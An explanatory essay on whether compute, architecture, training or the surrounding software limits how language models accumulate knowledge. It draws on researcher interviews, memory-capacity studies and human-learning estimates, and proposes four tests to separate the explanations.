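# Whether compute or architecture limits how language models accumulate knowledge

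## How language models store knowledge and what accumulating it means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. By repeating that step, it can answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Developers train the model by running an enormous amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers and changing the numbers a little at a time until the predictions improve. The trained model holds more facts than any person does. But companies usually stop changing the numbers once a model is in service, so a model that has worked for a firm for six months can retain nothing from that work.

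Language models may be limited in how they accumulate knowledge by a shortage of compute, meaning the arithmetic and memory spent on training or running a model. If so, longer inputs, more memory and more computation would remove the limit. The limit may instead come from architecture, the fixed layout of the network, which determines how information can flow and where it can be stored. If a model has no lasting place to store what it learns from experience, more compute may not help. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing where a model stores what it has learned and defining what it would mean for that knowledge to accumulate.

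### One sentence through a model

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) works through the example of "Michael Jordan plays", which a model should continue with "basketball". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, and Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Suppose that each of the three words is one token. The model looks up each token in a table and retrieves its embedding, a list of 8,192 numbers. These lists then pass through 80 layers in sequence, and each layer adds something to them. The entries in the lookup table and the numbers inside the layers are the model's weights, which are set during training and don't change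 when the model runs.

Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. From the list $x_i$ at position $i$, the layer computes a query $q_i$ (roughly, what this position is looking for), a key $k_i$ (what it has on offer) and a value $v_i$ (the content it passes on), each by multiplying $x_i$ with a block of weights. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, write out the arithmetic for a whole text at once. For a single position it comes to

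$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The model compares the query at position $i$ with the key of every token up to and including that position. Softmax converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and the output $z_i$ is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by those proportions. Every layer of Llama 3 70B does this in 64 parallel attention heads, each with its own learned weights. At the position of "Jordan", one head can find a strong match with "Michael" and copy information from that token to the current position.

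The second part of the layer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the 8,192 numbers to 28,672, suppresses the weak signals and shrinks the result back to 8,192. In Beckmann's account, the expansion detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and the shrinking step adds what the weights associate with that pair, such as basketball or the Chicago Bulls. A later attention head carries this to the position of "plays". After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at that position into a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens, and "basketball" should be among the most probable.

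A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the next pass. Every token goes through the same 80 layers, however hard it is to predict.

Beckmann calls the example idealised. It gives each feature its own neuron, whereas real models spread many features over the same neurons. Researchers also disagree about where the fact is stored. The common account treats the MLP as a lookup table. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small one-layer models on artificial facts and found that the embedding of each subject already contained all its attributes, overlaid on one another, and the MLP merely selected the one needed to answer the question. When they swapped in suitable embeddings for an entirely new set of facts and left the MLP unchanged, the model answered correctly. This is good evidence about small models but only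 suggestive about large ones. The dispute matters less for accumulation, because embeddings are weights too. On either account, a fact learned in training stays in the weights whether or not anyone asks about it, and storing another fact the same way means changing the weights.

### What the model holds while it reads

To choose the word after "basketball", the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens again. A token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so later tokens don't change its keys and values, and the software can store them in what is called the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, divide the work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the user's whole text and fills the cache. During decoding, it produces one token per step, reading the entire cache each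 time and adding one new entry per layer. In a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, every token adds 163,840 numbers to the cache, which is why long conversations take up so much memory.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

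Language models can improve at a task using information in their context, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model that is shown a dozen of a company's private product codes with their meanings can often decode a thirteenth. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports explanations at two levels. Some researchers have found attention heads that copy patterns. If a code appeared earlier, followed by its meaning, these heads make the same meaning more likely when the code appears again. Others describe the process more abstractly, as an approximation of statistical updating or of training, carried out in the model's intermediate results.

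### Weights, context and files

Knowledge can also be stored outside the network, in documents, databases or notes. Software searches these and copies what it finds into the context. Zhang and colleagues classify memory by where it is stored, how long it lasts, how it is written and how the model accesses it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) makes the same distinction between weights, context window and external storage.

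| | Weights | Context | External files |
|---|---|---|---|
| How knowledge gets in | Training adjusts the numbers | The model reads text, and each token adds to the KV cache | A person, a program or the model itself saves text or records |
| How long it lasts | Until someone trains or edits the model again | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the window | Until someone deletes it |
| How the model reads it back | The right cue triggers it during a forward pass | Attention matches queries to stored keys | Software finds it and puts it into the context |
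| How to correct it | Retraining or targeted editing | Removing the old text, or adding a correction after it | Editing, merging or deleting the entry |

The bottom row shows the sharpest contrast. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, find external stores the easiest to revise and audit, because each entry has a location and can have a recorded origin. A fact in the weights has no comparable location. Zhang and colleagues note that editing particular facts in sequence or in bulk easily disturbs others. Training on new material can also overwrite large amounts of old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

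Han and colleagues' main division instead groups the KV cache with the weights, because both are internal to the model. That helps an engineer decide where to put a memory component, but it puts the most durable store, the weights, under the same label as the least durable, the cache. The three-way split is more useful here, where the question is what survives until next month. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the KV cache as the standard case of short-term memory, since it preserves the detail of every token but only within the limits of the window, the memory budget and the session. The paper also surveys experimental designs, such as Google's Titans, that change some weights while the model is in use and so don't fit neatly into one category.

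The stores depend on one another. A file affects an answer only after some of it enters the context, and how the model interprets it depends on the weights. The page for GPT-6 Astra lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. A contract signed that autumn can reach the model only as text in its context, but the model interprets that text using what it learned about contracts in training.

### Why the conversation does not stay

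In a chat, the software usually sends the model the earlier turns again with each new message, so the model doesn't need to remember them. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, and the programmer's software sends the full history with each request. Anthropic has a trial feature, message threads, that keeps the conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

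The KV cache does not let a model accumulate knowledge from a conversation either. Li and colleagues describe how early systems freed the cache as soon as a request finished. Newer ones often keep it so that requests with the same opening don't need to process that opening again. This saves computation, but a kept cache gives the model only the information it would get by reading the same text again.

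Suppose a user spends an afternoon explaining to a model how the firm's fiscal year works. The explanation is then in the transcript and perhaps, for a while, in a cache, but the model's weights have not changed. If the user opens a new conversation the next day and the software does not load the transcript or a note about it, the model may repeat its original mistake. To make the lesson last, someone has to arrange for it to be saved to a file that later sessions will read, or train the model on it. Saving can work well. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 improves its outputs using its own notes. Unlike reading alone, saving also requires deciding what to write down.

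### Keeping, correcting, connecting and building

Cumulative knowledge here means knowledge that someone keeps, corrects, connects to other knowledge and uses to learn the next thing. Saving everything, as an archive does, is not enough. An invented example helps to separate the four abilities. It compares a buyer who joins a factory's purchasing department in January with a model that does the same job but starts afresh each day.

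In the first week, a colleague tells the buyer that any order above €5,000 needs the finance director's signature, and she still remembers this in March. This is an example of keeping knowledge. The model can do the same with a one-line note, provided it is given the note whenever it handles a large order.

In March the limit rises to €8,000. The buyer stops using the old figure, and she also stops sending €6,000 orders two days early to leave time for the signature. Correcting a fact therefore also means correcting whatever depended on it. In the model's files, someone may have updated the limit but left a line from February that still recommends sending the order two days early.

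Connecting facts is harder to observe, because nobody states the conclusion. In April the buyer hears that the valve supplier runs late at the end of every quarter. In May an engineer mentions that the plant will close for maintenance in the last week of June and will need valves then. The buyer therefore orders them for the start of June. The model's notes may also contain both facts. But if the facts are only in the notes, they have to come into the context together, and the model has to combine them without anyone asking about valves and shutdowns together.

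By June she is planning all the purchasing for the shutdown, and when the firm brings in new ordering software she picks it up quickly because she already knows what each field is for. This is building, in which what she learned earlier makes the next thing easier to learn. A model with complete and accurate notes could still need as much help with its sixth assignment as with its first.

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, present a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) organised around a similar idea. They define continual learning as acquiring, refining and applying knowledge from experience while retaining what was useful before. Connecting does not appear in that list, though their tasks call for it. In one, the model works for a team that maintains an older version of an open-source processor design, and five assignments follow in order:

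1. Compare the team's version with the latest one and list the bug fixes that matter.
2. Use that list to explain why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings.
3. Adapt the fixes to the old design, including one that relies on a signal the old design lacks, and rerun every test from the second assignment.
4. Recheck the original list for a new build and get the patched design through a security review, with the earlier patches still working.
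5. Write a notice of known faults for customers, rerun earlier tests on a still older version, and correct a draft wherever the measurements contradict it.

A model that had only stored the first list would complete the early part of the second assignment. The fourth and fifth require it to revise earlier conclusions and use them for a purpose not mentioned at the start.

### The update formula

Zhao and colleagues also give a compact way to write down what happens when a system learns from experience:

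$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights after $n$ updates. The stored state $s_n$ is everything the system retains outside the weights, such as notes, saved procedures and records of past cases. It belongs to the harness, the software around a model that runs its actions and manages its files and context. The experience $e_n$ is whatever is available to learn from, such as a day's emails and the finance director's complaint about one of the orders. The update procedure $U_n$ takes $\theta_n$, $s_n$ and $e_n$ and returns new weights, a new stored state or both.

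With the weights frozen, the usual case for a model in service, the formula shrinks to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

and everything the system learns has to fit into $s$. Training on new material changes $\theta$. Keeping notes and drawing lessons from feedback change $s$, and so does in-context learning if the software carries the relevant text forward. If it carries nothing forward, both terms come out as they went in, and the day is lost.

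Under the formula, any change counts as an update, even a mistaken note. The four abilities are used to judge whether the new state is better. The formula does help show where compute has an effect. More compute can allow a longer context or more notes, which enlarge $s$, or further training, which changes $\theta$. It can also allow longer deliberation on each problem, which Zhao and colleagues class as changing neither unless the system retains the result. A purchasing model that thinks ten times as long about every order may well order better, but unless it saves the result, it will have to work everything out again the next day.

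## The competing explanations and the tests that separate them

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, employs video editors who spend months learning what he and his audience like. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he asked the chief executive of Anthropic when a model would be able to learn the same things on the job. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds, and thought that existing methods might be enough. Patel doubted it. Other researchers have joined the argument, and several of them blame the way companies train the models, or the software around the models, rather than compute or architecture.

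### The case for longer context and better software

Amodei said that models already have broad knowledge and skills from training, and that in-context learning gives them something like a person's learning on the job, though a little weaker and more short-term. He estimated that a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read. To edit Patel's videos, a model could go through past edits, look up how people responded to earlier interviews and ask the staff questions. Amodei also saw a good chance that within a year or two companies would get a single model to keep learning on the job, but he thought that most of the economic value could arrive without it.

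Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since. Users also reported that models got worse as the text got longer. Amodei called this "an engineering and inference problem" and denied that it was a research problem. A company that serves long contexts has to fit the whole KV cache into its chips' memory, which takes compute. He added that a model may do badly on long texts because the company trained it on short ones, so even he does not attribute the problem to compute alone.

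Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives a much faster growth rate for context windows, about thirtyfold a year. If windows had kept growing that fast from 128,000 tokens at the end of 2023, they would have passed 100 million by the end of 2025. The 2026 models still have windows of about a million tokens, so growth must have slowed. The listed sizes can't show whether cost or something else slowed it.

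Amodei conceded that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when nobody hears or reads trillions of words. He suggested that training corresponds to something between evolution and a person's own learning, since a model starts from random weights and a brain does not. This may explain why training needs so much text, but it doesn't show that reading a long context can replace six months in a job. For that claim, Amodei relied on the example of programming. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Patel answered that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the code itself serves as an outside memory. Amodei took this as support, since the model had read in its context what a new employee needs months to learn. The example fits both views. Reading can replace experience where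 somebody has already written down what matters, but Patel doubted that many other jobs have such a record.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the record can be made. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he replied to a 2025 essay in which Patel described spending more than a hundred hours on small AI tools for his podcast. Patel had found that models did short writing tasks about half as well as he wanted, and that he could not give them the kind of feedback that makes an employee better. Lambert called this "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model could read. He had never tried it with his own newsletter, although its whole archive was an estimated 500,000 tokens, small enough to fit into an existing model.

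Lambert's remedy was "more context and more horsepower", along with software that finds the right material. He expected the results to become hard to distinguish from human learning, but did not expect models to learn the way people do. His forecast therefore combines a compute explanation with a harness explanation, and if both improve together, success would not show which had been the limit. The essay *When Memories Get Good* emphasizes the harness more. It assumes no breakthrough in updating weights during use, and proposes long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation as a substitute.

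### The case for new methods

Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' spending on environments where models practice using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He granted that it makes sense to teach common tools once, centrally, but much of a job is specific to one workplace. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. When an AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this, Patel replied that nobody can afford a separate training process for every such task in every laboratory. He expected early versions of continual learning in 2026 and thought that reaching the human level might take another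 five to ten years.

Amodei disputes the inference from spending. He says the environments are meant to provide variety so that models generalise to tasks they never practised, just as early language models began to generalise once developers trained them on text from across the internet. If he is right, the spending shows little about whether models can learn on the job.

By August 2026, Patel had made a sharper argument against notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Suppose a student tries the saxophone for one session, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and does the same. Patel argues that however many students take part, their notes would never let a newcomer play well at the first attempt. This is convincing for a physical skill but weaker for the purchasing job, where the new €8,000 limit fits on one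 line. The argument also requires a lot of office work to resemble playing the saxophone, which Patel believes but has not measured. He has also set out the opposite case, that if six months of work fitted into a context window and models learned well enough from it, nobody would need to update the weights.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the deepest problem was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He and Patel agreed that a student who also did well, but after only 100 hours of practice, would have the better career. Sutskever added that people know much less than a model and rely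 on continual learning instead. His argument was about how models learn, not about the network's architecture.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a different architecture. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, he said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI. His alternative, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions about that summary rather than the next word or pixel. He also envisions a companion system that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot running one version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen before. JEPA changes both the network and its training goal, so its success alone would not show that the architecture of current language models was the problem.

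Yuan Cao, a former Google DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a dense net whose holes shrink with more data and weights but never close. The architecture and weights are fixed once training ends, and Cao thinks this prevents a language model alone from producing truly new ideas. He wants to add a store of explicit concepts that the system can revise after deployment. His claim is about invention rather than learning on the job, since a buyer can learn about a factory's suppliers without having an original idea.

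Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind takes a middle position. Transformer quotes him as saying there is roughly a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, and that otherwise existing techniques will scale up to artificial general intelligence. In June 2026, 新浪网 (Sina) reported in *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) that he said long context does not solve long-term intelligence, and that AI agents still need memory, consolidation and a way not to forget. On December 3, after he had moved from chief executive to chairman, he told an audience at MIT that general intelligence might be only a few years away. According to 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he named two remaining gaps: models still fail on some basic questions, and they can't propose an original conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis.

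The question was still open among people who train models that autumn. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said the world of 2036 might not look radically different if models fail to generalise and continual learning proves too hard, though he thought this unlikely. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, asked how far the transformer with today's training is from the best learner that could run on a chip, a distance nobody has measured.

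### What "architecture" covers

Cao discusses fixed architecture and fixed weights together, but they are fixed for different reasons. In the narrow sense, architecture means only the network's layout. In the broad sense, it also includes the rule for what is allowed to change once the model is in use, and that rule usually keeps the weights frozen.

A company could choose a different rule for the same network. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) describes how Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a developer can also periodically train the entire system further. He expects such methods to teach a model someone's preferences, but not to change it radically.

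Companies still have reasons to keep the weights frozen. If every conversation changed a model, malicious users could train it to behave badly. Separate weights for each user would also be expensive, because, as Patel explains, chips run a model efficiently only when they produce text for many users at once from the same weights. For DeepSeek V3, a large open model, he estimates that the best number is more than 2,400 simultaneous texts. A single user with private weights might pay over a hundred times as much for the same computation. A large company could generate enough traffic to avoid this cost, and LoRA would avoid much of it if a small add-on could hold what the model had learned. So a limit that seems architectural, in the broad sense, can come partly from a shortage of compute.

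Unfreezing a model's weights does not guarantee that it will learn anything useful. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes a company releasing updated models more often from a model detecting its own failures and changing its weights in response. Catastrophic forgetting is another obstacle. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), and his colleague Javed say they believe a different learning algorithm would fix it. If they are right, the architecture does not cause the forgetting.

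### Training and harness as rival explanations

Training data and the training objective make up a third candidate. In reinforcement learning, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive a single grade. Patel points out that it learns only a handful of bits from each attempt, while animals learn from everything they observe along the way. For a grade of pass or fail the limit is easy to calculate. If the model passes with probability $p$, the grade carries on average

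$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is one bit when the model passes half the time and about 0.47 bits when it passes nine times in ten. More compute pays for more attempts, so a weak signal makes learning expensive without making it impossible. Sutskever makes a similar point about value functions, which estimate during an attempt whether it is going well. They would make training more efficient, he says, but anything they achieve is also possible without them, only more slowly. A poor training objective can therefore look like a shortage of compute.

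The harness is a fourth possible explanation. Two harnesses may both save the note about the €8,000 limit, but if only one ever loads it, only that system learns anything useful, even if both have the same network and compute budget. This is the part of Lambert's explanation that does not depend on compute.

### Four tests

To separate learning from general ability, a test can measure a system's gain, which is its score on a task with past experience minus its score on the same task without that experience. Suppose a model scores 40 without experience and 50 with three months of it, while a larger model scores 70 and 80. The larger model performs much better, but both gain 10 points. If people gain 30 points on the same tasks, both models fall 20 points short. Four tests can show what reduces this shortfall.

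1. **Compute test:** keep the architecture, raise compute, and see whether the shortfall shrinks.
2. **Architecture test:** keep compute the same and change the architecture. One version changes the layout with the weights frozen, and another keeps the layout but lets the weights update during use.
3. **Proof test:** ask whether a mathematical proof rules the task out for this architecture at any budget.
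4. **Training and harness test:** keep both compute and architecture, and change either the training before deployment or the software around the model.

The table gives what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the shortfall.

| Explanation | Compute test | Architecture test | Proof test | Training and harness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Shortfall keeps shrinking | Little change | No such proof | Little change |
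| Architecture, narrow sense | Shortfall levels off above zero | A new layout shrinks it, even with frozen weights | A proof may exist that covers every size of the layout | Little change |
| Architecture, broad sense (frozen weights) | Levels off while the weights stay frozen | Updating the weights shrinks it, even with the old layout | A proof may exist, but only for frozen weights | Little change |
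| Training data and objective | Shrinks slowly or levels off | Little change | No such proof | New training shrinks it |
| Harness | Little change | Little change | No such proof | A new harness shrinks it |

Sutskever's doubt about a hundredfold increase in scale and Amodei's confidence in longer context are both predictions about the compute test. A clean result is hard to get. A company that builds a larger model usually changes the training data as well, so comparing the new model with the old one tests several explanations at once. A longer context, a bigger network and longer deliberation use compute in different ways, and the failure of one is little evidence against the others. Gains also shrink as scores approach the maximum, because there is little room left for improvement. And a curve that flattens over a tenfold increase in compute may fall again later.

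The architecture test may change more than researchers intend. Titans, a Google design, adds a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights in response to surprising input. This changes both the layout and the rule that weights stay frozen, so either change could explain a better result. Scale is also a problem, because Google's researchers tested HOPE, a related model, with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, while outsiders estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less.

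New architectures also need a fair comparison with ordinary language models. Unreasonable Labs reported that its system had proposed a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, built in layers like a butterfly's wing. When a writer for the publication Transformer and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them. Neither was an expert, but without the comparison a reader might have credited the new architecture for the result.

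A proof can settle more than an experiment, but only within its assumptions. A device with room for 1,000 bits can't store every possible sequence of 1,001 coin flips exactly, however fast it runs. Buying a larger memory removes that limit, so it is a limit of budget. To show a limit of the architecture, a proof has to hold for that architecture at every size. It also has to describe the system people use, since a theorem about a single forward pass may not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps or saves files. Conversely, a proof that some set of weights could do the task does not show that training would find those weights.

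In the training and harness test, preparation can look like learning. If developers train a model on tasks like those in the test, it will score well because it already knows the work. Sutskever suspects that companies do this inadvertently when they design practice tasks with well-known evaluations in mind. Testing models on facts that arose after training, such as a private company's rules, reduces the problem. A better harness may also use more compute, by calling the model more often or loading more text, and it may contain notes that a person wrote. Patel's saxophone argument implies that, for some skills, no improvement in notes should close the gap. Researchers could check this on office tasks by giving a fresh model the best notes an experienced person can write.

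The explanations can also be true together, and testing one change at a time would miss their combined effect. Suppose a tenfold longer context alone raises the gain by 2 points, because nobody puts anything useful into the extra space, and better record-keeping alone raises it by 3, because most of the records don't fit. Together, they raise it by 15. Ten of those points appear only when both changes are made, and no calculation can divide them fairly between compute and harness. Lambert's position implies such a result. Testing it takes four runs: the original system, each change alone, and both together.

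## How much people learn, and with what resources

To judge whether models learn as people do, we need an estimate of how much people learn. In 1986, Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a billion bits take up 125 megabytes of computer memory.

### From memory tests to a billion bits

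*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer estimated the rate at which people store information. He gathered experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which detect even vague memories. Often a second group that had never encountered the material took the same test, and subtracting its score removed what an intelligent person could guess. Landauer converted the remainder into bits and divided by the time the volunteers had spent on the material. He got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

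At that rate, 16 waking hours a day (57,600 seconds) for 30 years give

$$2 \times 57{,}600 \times 365 \times 30 \approx 1.3 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

The estimate doesn't account for later forgetting and assumes that people take in new material all day, so it may be too high. It also leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Merkle thinks it is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

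*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) summarizes other ways Landauer reached the same order of magnitude. For pictures, he assumed that the mind files each one under a random code. Shorter codes would make a new picture more likely to match an old one by accident, so he could estimate the code's length from people's error rates. He got 10 to 14 bits per picture. Mollica and Piantadosi's own estimate covers only language. It comes to about 12.5 million bits for an adult, of which 12 million are word meanings (40,000 words at 300 bits each) and only about 700 are grammar. That would make language about 1% of Landauer's total.

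Much larger estimates of human memory, from $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ bits, come from counting the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells, and assuming that each holds a few bits. These figures estimate the brain's physical capacity, and nobody knows how much of it stores usable memories. When a critic challenged Landauer in 1988, he replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacity.

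### What a trillion weights can hold

Researchers have similarly measured storage in models by testing how much a model can reproduce. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated the fewest bits that could account for the models' accuracy. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no pattern to exploit, and found that models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

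Newer measurements fall at or below those values. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight on their larger sets, counting every weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.78 bits per weight for random labels.

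The open model Kimi K2 has a trillion weights (Kimi Team, 2025). At 2 bits each, they could hold 2 trillion bits, or 2,000 times Landauer's figure for a person. The range of 0.78 to 3.6 bits per weight gives 780 to 3,600 times that figure. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that this design reduced storage capacity by a factor of only 1.3.

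Ordinary training text is less favourable than clean biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and the model met each useful fact only 100 times, storage of useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. At that rate a trillion weights would hold 50 billion bits, still 50 times the figure for a human lifetime, though this extrapolates from small models to one at least several hundred times larger. If synapse counts are the right measure of what the brain holds, a model may hold less, but its capacity should then be measured by its hardware too. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion weights occupy $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which is within the range for synapses.

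Storage looks like even less of a problem for the factory buyer's six months of learning. Suppose she works 125 eight-hour days and learns at Landauer's rate. She retains 7.2 million bits, which would need 3.6 million weights at 2 bits each, or about four for every million weights in K2. A trained model may have no spare capacity, since Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they are full and then begin replacing specifics with general patterns. But adding that many weights would take few extra resources.

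Size limits how many obscure facts a model knows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 factual questions. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size, so better designs had not substituted for more weights. For stored facts, this is good evidence for the compute explanation. But people accumulate knowledge while retaining far fewer facts, so they must be doing something other than storing more facts.

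### Fewer words, and rising returns

People also learn from much less text. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that a college-aged person has encountered about 350 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses an estimate of 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 11.6 trillion words, roughly 33,000 times the college-age estimate. Even if a person has encountered a billion words by age 30, Kimi K2 trained on more than 11,000 times as many.

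A word in a conversation comes with a scene, a speaker and a chance to ask what it means, so word counts for people and models don't measure the same thing. Some people also argue that sight, sound and touch give a child as much data as a model gets. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay, replies that most of this input is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen, and that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence. It also argues that children's freedom to choose what they learn doesn't explain the gap, since they may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. These replies make raw sensory volume an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule out a benefit from conversation.

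Language models usually train on far more words than children hear, but they can learn much of grammar from a child-sized amount of text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), children reach adult-like grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. On a test that asks which of two sentences is grammatical, the best small model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of the speech around individual children. Adding more transcripts improved the models' grammar reasonably well, but helped less with word meanings and knowledge of the world.

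Children also get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. He described a child's ability at age $t$ as

$$\theta(t) = \xi + \kappa \log(t/a_0) + \log H$$

where $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency, $a_0$ a reference age and $H$ a constant for waking hours. The odds that the child says a particular word are $e^{\theta - \delta}$, where $\delta$ is the word's difficulty, so they grow in proportion to $t^\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally. A word that a child has one chance in a thousand of saying at 15 months would then have two chances in a thousand at 30 months. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the same word would have about six chances in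 ten.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models, which are small, early language models, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their equivalent of $\kappa$ stayed around 1. They kept learning, but what they already knew did not help them learn new words faster (the ability called building in the buyer's example). Frank names two possible causes of the children's acceleration. Their memory and processing speed mature, which resembles a computer getting faster, and they use the language they know to work out the rest, which is cumulative learning. He can't separate the two with his data. His small models also don't show how a frontier model would learn from new experience after training.

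### Thirty years of computation

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating the answer and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gave most weight to estimating the arithmetic operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. On that basis he found $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ are needed.

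Thirty years are about $9.5 \times 10^8$ seconds. To calculate a model's training compute, *NITP* (2026) uses a common rule of six operations per active weight per token, which covers the forward pass and the calculations that adjust the weights. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active weights, so its initial training took about

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

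| Brain's operations per second | Over 30 years | Kimi K2's training compute in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{21}$ | About 310 times as much |
| $10^{15}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{23}$ | About 3 times as much |
| $10^{17}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ | About one thirty-second |
| $10^{21}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{29}$ | About one 320,000th |

K2 dates from July 2025, and its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. Leading companies don't disclose the size of their closed models, so the same calculation isn't possible for those models.

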